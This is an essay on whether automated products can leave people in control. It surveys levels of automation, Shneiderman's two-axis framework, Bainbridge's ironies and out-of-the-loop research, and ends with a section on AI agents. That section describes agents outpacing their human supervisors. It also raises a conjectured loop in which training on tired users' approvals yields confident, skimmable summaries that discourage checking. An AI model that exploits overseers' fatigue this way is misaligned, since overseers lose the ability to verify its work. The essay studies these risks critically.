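# Can AI-powered products be highly automated and still leave people in control?

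## What automation, control and override mean

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Human control is a person's power to set a system's goals and limits and to steer, stop, correct or undo what it does. Many designers, engineers and regulators assume that a product can gain one only by giving up some of the other. That is not obviously true of a phone keyboard, which guesses the next word and replaces words that look misspelt. It does far more than a typewriter did, but its owner can ignore the guess, restore the original spelling or switch the correction off. However, the power to fix a word is little use if nobody looks at the word, as when someone sends a message with a wrongly "corrected" name in it.

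An override is a user's act of replacing or cancelling what the automation has decided or is doing, such as retyping a name that autocorrect has changed. Not every kind of automation calls for overrides, because machines take part in tasks in different ways. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Automation*, a chapter of their textbook on human–computer interaction, describe machines that extend what a person does (power steering adds force to the driver's own turn of the wheel), machines that relieve the person of a chore (an automatic gearbox, or autocomplete on a keyboard), and machines that do one part of a task and leave the rest to the person. Their example of the third kind is a spell checker that underlines a doubtful word and changes nothing until the writer picks an alternative. Autocorrect may use much the same language software, but it makes the change itself.

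### The scales of automation

Engineers have mostly described such differences with levels of automation, a single scale that runs from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. The best-known version has ten levels and goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. In the wording that later authors usually reproduce, the computer at level 4 suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Autocorrect belongs somewhere near level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the person.

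The trade-off is built into the wording of the levels. From level 5 upward, each description gives the computer more to do and the person less say. At first the person must approve an action, then has only a limited time to veto it, then is told about it afterward, and finally is not told at all. A single number therefore records both how much the machine does and how much the person can decide, so the scale has no place for a system in which both are high. The scale also omits who chose the goal and whether actions can be reversed. A program that acts first and then lets its user reverse everything gets the same level as a program whose actions are final, provided that both report what they did.

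In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made the scheme more flexible by dividing a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting) and letting each have its own level of automation. In Hornbæk and colleagues' examples, a radar sensor that locks on to a target automates some of the acquiring, and a display that projects a plant's future output from past readings automates some of the analysis. A cockpit system that recommends a way to avoid hitting the ground, but leaves the pilot free to ignore the advice, is at about level 4 on the deciding stage. A system that takes over when the pilot fails to act is somewhere from level 5 to level 8, depending on how much time and notice the pilot gets.

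The four-stage model is more precise, since it can describe a product that gathers and analyses everything by machine and still leaves the decision to its user. Within each stage, however, more automation still means less human control, because each stage has a single scale from low to high. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and reads the four stages as implying, like the ten levels, that full automation is the goal. That seems too strong, because the model's stated purpose was to help designers decide how much to automate, and it was presented with a warning that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

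The usual scale for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard the engineering body first issued in 2014. Its six levels are No Driving Automation (Level 0), Driver Assistance (1), Partial Driving Automation (2), Conditional Driving Automation (3), High Driving Automation (4) and Full Driving Automation (5). SAE assigns a level by the roles of the person, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle in the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, managing speed and watching for hazards. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole task while it is switched on. SAE calls Levels 3 to 5 "Automated Driving Systems", and its magazine, SAE Update (2021), reported that Levels 1 and 2 had been labelled "Driver Support Systems" as a counterpart.

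A driver can hand work over to the car and keep the power to direct it, as happens at Level 2. The trade-off here comes from treating driving as a fixed amount of work to divide between the two. Shneiderman's summary of Level 2 has the driver's hands off the wheel and foot off the pedal. Under the fuller SAE wording, which *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes, the driver also supervises at all times, decides when to switch the system on or off, and takes over the whole task immediately whenever necessary, while the system must disengage immediately on request. By this definition, the driver has the authority to overrule a car that steers and sets its speed by itself.

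An SAE level does not show whether the driver is really in command. SAE defines a person's role by what the design expects of them, whatever they actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The manufacturer assigns the level, which reflects the manufacturer's intent and applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car. SAE also leaves out automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control because they intervene only for a moment, so a car could gain many automated functions of this sort without moving up the scale.

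Canellas and Haga, writing as members of an engineering association's AI policy committee, criticize SAE's levels for describing only what the machine can do, and not how driver and machine should work together. The omission matters outside engineering because the US road-safety regulator has adopted the levels as its own categories. Technology and Society also objects to the numbering, because a scale that rises toward full automation implies that progress means more autonomy and does little to help the public judge which automation is beneficial. SAE's own text, however, presents the levels as a classification that imposes no requirements on designers.

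Thomas Sheridan had much the same experience with the ten levels. In 2000, in a remark that Shneiderman quotes, he expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the published descriptions. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he explains that he and Verplank proposed the levels to counter the then-popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and that they never meant the original report to guide design. Many readers nevertheless took the levels as evidence that a designer must pick one point on a line. Canellas and Haga report that by 2018 Sheridan was citing the regulator's car categories as an example of levels that did not suit their setting.

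In *Automation*, an undated essay, Sheridan calls it "silly" to regard automation and human intelligence as mutually exclusive, because some combination of people and machines works better than either alone. But this claim is about performance, and a combination can perform very well while the person in it decides almost nothing. Telling whether the person is in charge requires a closer look at control.

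### The forms of control

A user can have power over an automated system in several distinct ways, and a product may offer some of them and withhold others.

- Setting goals and limits: the user tells the system what to achieve and what to leave alone, as a driver does by entering a destination or a typist by choosing a language.
- Choosing how much help to take: the user keeps the word suggestions, say, and turns the automatic corrections off.
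- Approving: the system proposes an action and waits for a yes.
- Interrupting: the user stops an action that is under way.
- Overriding: the user puts a different decision in place of the machine's, or takes over the work.
- Undoing: the user restores the state of things before the machine acted.

These powers apply at different times, and the task limits which of them a designer can offer. Autocorrect works too fast for anyone to interrupt, but a user can reverse it with a tap or two. A driver can brake at any moment but cannot undo a collision. The ten levels deal mostly with approval, veto and notice, so a product that ranks high on that scale may still give its user a great deal of control through goals set beforehand or corrections made afterwards.

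Control also has levels. Hornbæk and colleagues separate strategic control (where to go) from tactical control (whether to merge into the next lane now), operational control (what distance to keep from the car ahead) and execution (moving the wheel). They borrow a comparison with horse riding, in which the rider gives the horse a loose rein on a familiar path and attends only to the destination, but tightens the rein and directs each movement when the horse goes wrong. They argue that both kinds of rein should be available, and that many partly automated cars only let the driver switch between full control and none. A passenger in a self-driving taxi could fairly be said to control the destination but not the lane.

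Engineers call it supervisory control when a machine acts and a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. An operator on a ship might teach a robot arm on the seabed to take a nut off a bolt, start the routine with one button, and press another if the arm slips. Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing faults, intervening, and learning from experience. Even with all these tasks, a supervisor may be idle for long stretches. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the new jobs that automation had created as having very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

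An interlock is a built-in limit that blocks a dangerous action, whether the user or the machine attempts it. Shneiderman's examples include a breath-test device that stops a drunk driver from starting the car and train-control systems that keep the engineer from taking a curve too fast. An interlock deliberately limits what the user can do, and treating that as the same kind of control failure as a machine ignoring its operator would be odd. A fair measure of control therefore has to account for which powers a user has lost and why.

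Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Canellas and Haga describe it as a matter of attention as well as trust, because people who have accepted an automated judgment as correct tend to disregard contrary information or not look for it. Such people have every form of control listed above but use none of them. Many writers therefore reserve "meaningful human control" for cases where the person can understand, influence and answer for what the system does, rather than merely having a button.

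The vocabulary still matters now that software can start tasks without a prompt. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the opening chapter of a handbook, Xu (2026) accepts that AI systems may act on their own initiative but requires that people keep leadership and ultimate authority over them. "Authority" could mean any of the six powers, so it could describe a manager who can shut a system down or one who approves each step.

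### Three meanings of "mutually exclusive"

People who call automation and control mutually exclusive may be making any of three claims: that the two conflict by definition, that no one can design a product with plenty of both, or that people who have both will not use the control in practice. These claims are easy to confuse, and a study that provides strong evidence against one may provide none against another.

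If control means doing the work by hand, automation trivially conflicts with it, because the machine does that work instead. If control means the power to set goals and to steer, stop, correct or undo, the two don't conflict by definition. Power steering supplies more of the effort, but the driver still chooses the direction. An elevator does all the lifting, yet its passengers think of themselves as operating it, as Shneiderman observes of users of mature devices generally. These examples seem enough to settle the question, which is about meaning and so can't be settled by experiment.

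A single product that combines extensive automation with extensive control would disprove the claim that no product can be designed to do so. The claim is harder to dismiss when it is limited to a particular kind of task, because success with a photo editor would do little to show that a car can combine the two at motorway speed. Shneiderman plots human control and automation on separate axes so that both can be high, but he grants that airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers must act too quickly for anyone to intervene. Useful evidence comes from working products and from experiments that compare the results of giving people more or less control over the same automation.

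Showing that a product's controls work does not answer the claim that people lose control in practice, because that claim allows that the controls exist and function. In their case against Level 2 cars, Canellas and Haga do not dispute that the driver may take over at any moment, but they argue that someone with nothing to do except watch will lose track of the situation and be in no position to take over well. Xu likewise lists automation bias, the erosion of skill and a loss of meaningful control among the risks of generative AI, the software that produces text and images. To test such claims, researchers have to record how people behave: how often they check the machine's work, when they override it, whether the result improves, and whether they can still do the task after months of leaving it to the machine. A user who almost never overrides may have stopped paying attention, or may have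 found nothing to correct. Where people do fail to use their controls, researchers have to change the interface and keep the task the same to find out whether the fault lies with human attention in general or with one poor interface.

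## The case that a product can have both

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has long argued that designers can combine extensive automation with extensive human control. He once thought otherwise, and he admits that his own textbook drew human control and computer automation as opposite ends of a single line. Much of his later view already appeared in a debate he held in 1997.

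### Direct manipulation against agents

Shneiderman and Maes (1997) disagreed in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* over whether people should operate software themselves or delegate tasks to it. Maes led a group at MIT's Media Laboratory that built software agents, programs that learn a user's interests and act on the user's behalf. Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect within about a tenth of a second, and can reverse each step.

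Shneiderman showed the audience FilmFinder, which plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity. Users dragged a slider to remove films that were too long or picked a category such as drama, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained. A similar display plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders. His team noticed odd lines in it and took them for a software bug, but they turned out to be a group of drug arrests from one county on one day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern that the eye picks up at a glance.

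Maes replied that such displays suited trained people with orderly data, but the web was disorderly and always changing, and most of its users had no training and too much to keep track of. Her group's Kasbah project was a marketplace where a user could tell an agent to ask $12 for a second-hand CD, accept no less than $9, and take up to two months to sell it, then leave the agent to haggle. Maes compared this to leaving a car with a mechanic, where the owner doesn't mind giving up control over the details as long as the job gets done. Kasbah's sellers kept some control by setting the goal, the price floor and the deadline, but they gave up the chance to judge each offer.

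Shneiderman then conceded "half a point". He thought the interface should stay predictable, but he welcomed adaptive algorithms in the processes "below the table", as long as they didn't upset the user's expectations. In a car, for example, the driver turns the key and presses the pedal while algorithms under the hood adjust the engine to the temperature and the fuel mixture. Maes insisted that users must be able to bypass an agent, and she imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted films the user might like. According to the textbook chapter *Automation*, mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the user or the software can take the next step, grew out of the pair's agreement that people should be able to manipulate agents directly.

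Shneiderman and Maes were closer than his 2021 essay suggests. The essay recalls her as the advocate of "machine autonomy", but in 1997 she said she preferred to avoid the term "autonomous agents". They still differed over how much people want to decide. Maes thought that users sometimes want to be couch potatoes and have a film suggested to them, while Shneiderman thought that people want to feel that they did the job themselves and that they should answer for the result.

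### Control and automation on separate axes

Shneiderman's 2020 paper turned the concession into a chart, the two-dimensional framework, with human control on the vertical axis and automation on the horizontal one. The view he was attacking had real adherents. Shneiderman quotes Google's design guidebook of the time, which told designers of AI products that there is "an essential balance between automation and user control". On his chart a designer can raise either without lowering the other, and he gives examples for all four quadrants:

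- Low automation and low control: simple devices such as clocks and mousetraps, and also land mines.
- Low automation and high control: riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking, playing with children. People do these things for the pleasure of doing them and getting better at them, so a machine that took over would defeat the purpose.
- High automation and low control: fast-acting devices such as airbags and implanted defibrillators, along with predictable jobs such as an automatic gearbox's choice of gear.
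- High automation and high control: elevators and phone cameras now and, as a goal for research, systems for complex and poorly understood tasks whose circumstances vary.

Shneiderman says that designers should "often, but not always" aim for the last of these. The reasoning seems to be that when a task is predictable, designers can foresee the cases and let the machine handle them, but when it isn't, someone has to be able to supply what the designers didn't know. Shneiderman accepts the implication that people need less control as a task becomes more standardized, and gives elevator shafts as an example. That seems hard to reconcile with a chart that puts the elevator among the products with high human control.

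Two regions of the chart mark dangers. One, at the far right, is excessive automation. Shneiderman's main example is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which the manual did not mention. The other is excessive human control, where a design lets people make deadly mistakes. He thinks we should regard such mistakes as design failures, and his remedy is the interlock. For instance, a jet's reverse thrusters engage only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven stays locked while it is above 600°F.

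Interlocks have drawbacks too. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, asks whether cars should refuse to go more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit. He thinks this would save many lives, but it would also slow down a parent rushing an injured child to hospital, and he leaves the question open. So the ideal product has as much control as people have good reason to want, rather than the maximum of both control and automation. How much control that is depends partly on a value judgment, so it can't be determined from a list of features alone.

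### Four designs for a painkiller pump

Shneiderman's most detailed example is patient-controlled analgesia, in which patients recovering from surgery or with severe cancer decide when they receive pain medication. He sketches four designs for it, one for each combination of low or high automation and low or high human control.

| Design | Human control | Automation | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
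| Drip bag | Low | Low | Delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals |
| Sensor-run pump | Low | High | Chooses doses by time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors |
| Trigger pump | High | Low | Delivers a dose when the patient squeezes a trigger, within safety limits |
| Combined pump | High | High | Delivers a dose when the patient squeezes a trigger, and works out how large it should be |

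The sensor-run pump cannot detect how much pain the patient feels. The trigger pump solves this by letting the patient request a dose. Since a patient could then overdose, an interlock blocks further doses for six to ten minutes after each one and caps the total over one to four hours.

In the combined pump, the patient still squeezes the trigger to get more medicine. Sensors and machine learning fit the dose to the patient and the disease. An interlock still prevents an overdose, and the patient can find out how the pump works and why the limits matter. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of these pumps, deal with power cuts and other failures, review the logs, and collect data for improving the next model.

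The patient decides less with the combined pump than with the trigger pump. Squeezing the trigger determined both the timing and the amount of medicine, within the limits, but now the machine determines how much each squeeze delivers. Shneiderman nevertheless rates both designs as high in human control. He could reply that patients want to control their pain rather than the dose, and that a squeeze controls pain better when the dose is well judged. This is plausible, and a hospital could test it by comparing how much pain patients report with each pump and how often their squeezes deliver no medicine. Shneiderman offers no such comparison. He cites a 2001 source for the safety and effectiveness of patient-controlled pumps, but the combined pump is only a proposal.

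### Elevators, cameras and kinds of control

Shneiderman thinks the details of the interface determine whether a highly automated product leaves its user in control. He recommends six features, called the Prometheus Principles. The interface should be consistent, so that users can work out what they want, express it and change their minds. It should keep the things users are working on, and what they can do with them, in view at all times. Users should be able to work in quick, small steps that they can take back, and each step should get a useful response. The interface should also show how far a task has got and report when it is finished. The middle items are largely unchanged from the direct manipulation of 1982, but he now applies them to machines that do much more by themselves. He also says that applying the principles involves trade-offs, so designers have to test the results.

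An elevator is highly automated but still gives passengers control. The button lights up when someone presses it, a display shows which floor the car has reached, and a tone announces its arrival. The system does the work of the old human operator and more. It opens the doors only at a floor, positions several cars according to the time of day and the number of passengers, and keeps the car from falling even if a cable breaks. Firefighters and furniture movers can override it. Ordinary passengers choose only a direction and a floor, but few want to control anything else, which may be why their control feels complete.

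The phone camera is a better test because its users want more from it. The screen continuously shows the picture they would get if they pressed the button. The phone sets the aperture and focus, steadies the image and compensates for difficult light. The user frames the shot, zooms, chooses a mode such as portrait or panorama, and can force the flash on or off. Afterwards the user can crop the picture or change its brightness. Shneiderman says that more advanced cameras give users more control.

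Shneiderman had an early lesson in what happens without such an interface. During the 1997 debate, Maes suggested that his autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using that camera to photograph the event, and almost all of his pictures came out blurred because it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman partly blamed himself for not explaining the camera, and perhaps also the manufacturer for providing no suitable feedback. A modern phone also focuses automatically, but the user can easily see when it has focused on the wrong thing and touch the right one. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that some failures attributed to automation are failures of the interface.

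In his 2022 essay, Shneiderman distinguishes four types of control. One is degree of control, his alternative to levels of automation. It lets people choose how much help they want with a particular task, as drivers do when they decide whether to use automatic parking. In another type, shared control, the person handles some features and the computer handles others. In a navigation app, for instance, the user sets the destination, the software works out possible routes based on traffic conditions, and the user picks one.

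The idea of time frames of control covers cases where a machine is in charge from moment to moment and people are in charge over longer periods. NASA's Mars rovers find their own way around obstacles, while controllers on Earth decide where the rovers explore. In an airliner, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, ground controllers and airline managers change speeds and flight plans by the hour, and managers make maintenance decisions by the week. This seems to be the most useful of the four ideas, since it shows how a person can have no say over an individual decision but still have a great deal of say over the pattern of decisions. However, slower control is only useful if people can act before the damage is done.

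Finally, evolution of control means that the right balance between automation and human control changes as a device improves. Early automatic gearboxes worked poorly, and drivers took decades to adopt them widely. The gearboxes now generally outperform people, but drivers can still take over on steep hills or icy roads.

### Does the user control the task that the machine performs?

In Shneiderman's own example of shared control, the photographer controls the composition, the zoom and the moment, and the software controls the aperture, colour balance and focus. In The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022), he also describes combining high automation "for some tasks" with high human control for "creative and personal preference tasks". A sceptic can say that this is the old trade-off applied to smaller pieces, because no single task is high in both, and the camera counts as high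 in both only when its tasks are added together. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens could describe the same camera using their separate scales for separate stages, without a second axis.

The best reply starts from touch-to-focus. A phone camera focuses every picture automatically, but the user can tell it to focus somewhere else. The user gains control and the phone does no less work, so focusing is high in both automation and control. The sceptic might object that this only divides the job again, with the user choosing the target and the phone adjusting the lens. But that objection counts only manual work as control, and by that definition every automated product reduces control.

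Automating a small task can also give people more control over the larger one. When a phone camera sets the aperture, someone who never learned to do it can take the picture they want in a dim room. Whether users gain control depends on what they care about, and Shneiderman says only that people are "usually happy" to leave such settings to the camera. A photographer who wants a particular aperture has less control if the phone provides no way to set it.

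Neither reply helps when the machine makes the decision the user cares about and the user can't change it. If a program ranks job applicants and lets the employer adjust only the layout of the list, the employer controls nothing important. To give the employer real control, the designer has to provide some power over the ranking itself.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) notes Shneiderman's interest in sliders that let users change how much weight an AI recommender gives each factor and see what difference it makes. FilmFinder was a simpler version, in which the user set all the criteria and the computer did all the filtering. These are stronger examples than the camera because the control and the automation clearly concern the same task, though they do not show that users will choose sensible weights.

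### Examples without measurements

Shneiderman gives no scale for either axis, so the same device can end up in two places. He lists anti-lock brakes among the devices that leave no time for human control, and later uses them as an example of products that combine high control with high automation. Automatic gearboxes also appear in both groups. Both placements of the brakes make sense, since a driver cannot control the individual pulses but has better command of the car on a slippery road. The brakes' quadrant depends on whether the task is regulating brake pressure or steering the car safely to a stop.

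Shneiderman cites surgical robots as automation that gives surgeons finer control. In *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Angelique Taylor, who designs robots for hospitals, places the Da Vinci surgical robot under high control and low automation. The two may agree about what the robot does and differ only over whether to count it as automation. Taylor also argues that how controllable a system should be depends heavily on where people use it, and that rapid, repetitive factory work may call for high automation and low control.

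At the end of the 1997 debate, Shneiderman pleaded with designers of agents to test their systems on real users doing real tasks. He supported his own framework with examples rather than tests of this kind. He acknowledges this gap in the 2020 paper, where he calls for objective measures of control and autonomy tied to particular tasks. In the abstract of another paper from that year, he says that some people will challenge his ideas and that research will validate them.

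Measurement may be difficult. In *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*, a review of his 2022 book, Killoran and Park (2024) support combining high automation with high human control. But they doubt the book's scale for measuring trustworthiness, which relies on subjective items such as "fairness was tested", and worry that it could become a superficial substitute for real testing. Control over a particular task looks easier to measure than trustworthiness. A researcher could ask people to produce a specific result, then record whether they succeed, how long they take, and how much of the machine's output they can change.

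One clear example could show that a product can be highly automated and still leave people in control, but advising designers to usually aim for both requires evidence that such products work better than the alternatives.

### Whose control it is

HFES's human-factors reviewer reads the framework as a call for the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervisory control. This is narrower than what Shneiderman says. It fits the Mars rovers and the pump's control centre well, but it fits the phone camera less well because the photographer is busy the whole time. If the reviewer is right, the framework also has the problem of the idle supervisor. Shneiderman's list of remaining questions includes the difficulty of staying vigilant when people seldom act and the loss of skills they may need when automation fails.

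A hostile reviewer in The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, asks which humans have control. Shneiderman proposes that regional centres should supervise traffic as drivers do less, and that authorized police, fire and ambulance crews could take control of nearby cars. The reviewer points out that this gives control to humans other than the driver. Similarly, in the pump example, the control centre gives more power to hospital staff but not to the patient. A single axis for "human control" doesn't distinguish between these people, so a product could move up the chart while its user lost influence. A designer could avoid this by drawing a separate chart for each person involved, such as the patient and the nurse. The New Atlantis reviewer also complains that the book has few concrete examples, which is hard to reconcile with the human-factors reviewer's praise for its many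 examples, from spell checkers to cars.

Each of the book's first four parts ends with a chapter that includes a "skeptic's corner", where Shneiderman answers possible objections. The Next Web reports two arguments for leaving controls out: people make many mistakes, and few users will learn the controls or bother to use them. Shneiderman replies that good interface design can deal with both problems.

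In 1997, an audience member asked about mistakes in cockpits and medical systems. Maes answered that she had kept to uses where mistakes do little harm. Shneiderman said that in an emergency, operators who can't predict what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it could have helped them. He therefore recommended simple, predictable systems and thorough training. On this account, bad overrides often happen because the machine is too hard to understand. That may well be true in some cockpits, but it assumes that people who understand a system will override it at the right moments, and the examples of elevators and phone cameras don't show whether they will.

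## The case that more automation leaves people less control

Canellas and Haga's worry about drivers who only watch is one case of a more general argument. As a machine does more of a task, the person loses track of what is going on and, with less practice, slowly forgets how to do the task. When the machine makes a mistake, the person can still override it, but notices too late or can't do any better. Researchers call this loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem.

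Shneiderman's chart places a product according to its design, so a cockpit's position on the chart stays the same even if the pilot's skills decline. His critics see control as an ability that people can lose even when the product's design hasn't changed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic version of this argument. It is mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator must step in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them, but leave them whatever tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. These tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over if it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

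People need practice to take over from an automated system. Experienced operators can move a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. An operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

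Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades in the same way. People recall it easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over quickly doesn't have that time, and neither does a driver whose car suddenly returns control to them.

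Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance as evidence that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms must detect rare faults, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

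Bainbridge's last objection applies even to an alert, well-trained operator. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer an impossible task. The problem is much smaller where people can judge a result more easily than they can produce it. A photographer can see that a picture is blurred without knowing how the camera focuses, which may be why phone cameras are such good examples for Shneiderman.

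Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast things go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic too, and if no reliable automatic response is possible and a failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For slower failures, operators need regular practice, either on a simulator or by briefly running the plant by hand each shift. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control.

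Another of Bainbridge's remedies keeps the operator in control but can reduce the machine's performance. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when a different method would work better. Training operators also costs money, and Bainbridge suspected that the most successful systems would need the most training because their operators would so rarely have to step in.

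However, one of the studies she cites gives mixed evidence that automation reduces awareness. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. They suggested that the autopilot freed the pilots to think during an emergency. So the effect of automation depends partly on how people use the attention it frees.

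Mica Endsley, another human-factors researcher, argued in 2017 that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is happening and be able to take over. She called this the "automation conundrum". It means that each improvement in the automation makes the remaining failures harder for people to handle.

Improvements like these can still make a system safer overall. Suppose that a system fails 100 times a year and its operators handle 90 of the failures well. Engineers then cut failures to ten a year, and the operators, now out of practice, handle only half of them well. Badly handled failures fall from ten a year to five. The operators have less control, in the sense that they are less able to step in successfully, but the system is safer, so the loss of control need not be a reason to remove the automation.

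### Performance when the automation fails

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare a high degree of automation (DOA) to a tall tree, which falls harder than a short one. Three of them had helped test this idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one stage of a task, or if it took on a later stage, such as choosing what to do as well as analysing the information.

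The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 (one thing always falls as the other rises) to +1 (they always rise together). With more automation, performance improved while the automation worked (+0.51). When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more of it did worse (−0.34). Workload and awareness of the situation both fell slightly (−0.24 and −0.29). Of the 11 studies that measured awareness, though, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

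The trade-off was sharpest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown, although only two of the six seem to have measured the latter. A plausible explanation is that people who choose their own actions have to keep thinking about the situation. If so, designers worried about breakdowns should let the machine gather and analyse the information but leave the choice of action to the user.

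These figures show the direction of the effects but not their size. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment according to which differences were statistically significant, so a small loss and a disastrous one could produce the same correlation. Participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, who had at most a few hours to learn the task and so had little skill to lose. The results are therefore better evidence about awareness than about the gradual loss of expertise that worried Bainbridge.

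Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that such findings may not apply to complex work. They looked separately at the four experiments whose participants were not students. In one, military personnel working outside their area of expertise performed routine tasks worse with more automation. Another, with air traffic controllers, found no effect on anything it measured. Only the experiment with airline pilots found the expected benefit to routine performance. These results give the trade-off little support, but they are also weak evidence against it, because only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a breakdown.

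Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with different amounts of automation. The crews' awareness increased with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. The expected effects on workload and handling failures did not appear.

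The strongest point in the reply by Wickens and colleagues is that the automation kept working in the failure scenarios. The automation was software that guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure-relief system, and the failure was a valve that did not close. Such software could well help crews manage that fault, but the prediction is about what happens when the software itself stops working or is wrong. Wickens and colleagues also point out that the experiment did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. On the awareness questionnaire, crews had to say which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

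In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), the two researchers return to the definition of failure and use three aviation incidents to argue that too narrow a definition limits what models of human performance can explain. Automation can cause trouble while working as programmed, for example when a broken sensor feeds it false readings, but a stuck valve is still not a failure of the software that guides the crew.

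The nuclear experiment and the meta-analysis may both be right, since they concern different events. Automation can help people deal with trouble elsewhere in the plant and still leave them worse off when the automation itself fails. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found a similar benefit in another complex control environment. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, in disrupted periods as well as normal ones, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. But these were disruptions to the work, not failures of the automation. A more direct test would give licensed crews reliable software for several weeks and then have it skip a step or misreport a valve's position.

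### Loss of skill in the use of AI

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction along the way. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

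An agent's user has to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its use of other software faster than anyone can read them, and it may ask for permission so often that the user stops paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers coped by taking shortcuts, such as trusting the agent to follow its plan or assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. They add that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill to judge the results. That would be worse than the loss of skill Bainbridge described, because these people would have no earlier skill to restore.

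The evidence that using AI does lasting harm to people's skills is weaker than the evidence that they check its work poorly. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions on EEG. This may only mean that they left some of the thinking to the model. The programmers' shortcuts show how they behave when they have an agent, and they might check well if they had more time. To show a loss of skill, researchers would need to test people without AI before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with similar people who did not use it.

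The slogan also combines two possible causes. One is that people stop practising a task because an agent does it. The other is that supervising is tiring and dull. A programmer who writes code by hand three days a week and supervises agents on the other two might get bored supervising but keep their coding skill. Practice would address the first cause, while shorter supervision sessions would address the second.

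Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human reactions and may count an approval as a success. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training on their approvals could produce agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful checking even rarer. This is a conjecture, and a developer could weaken the loop by comparing approvals with an independent check of whether the work was right.

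### Remedies and objections

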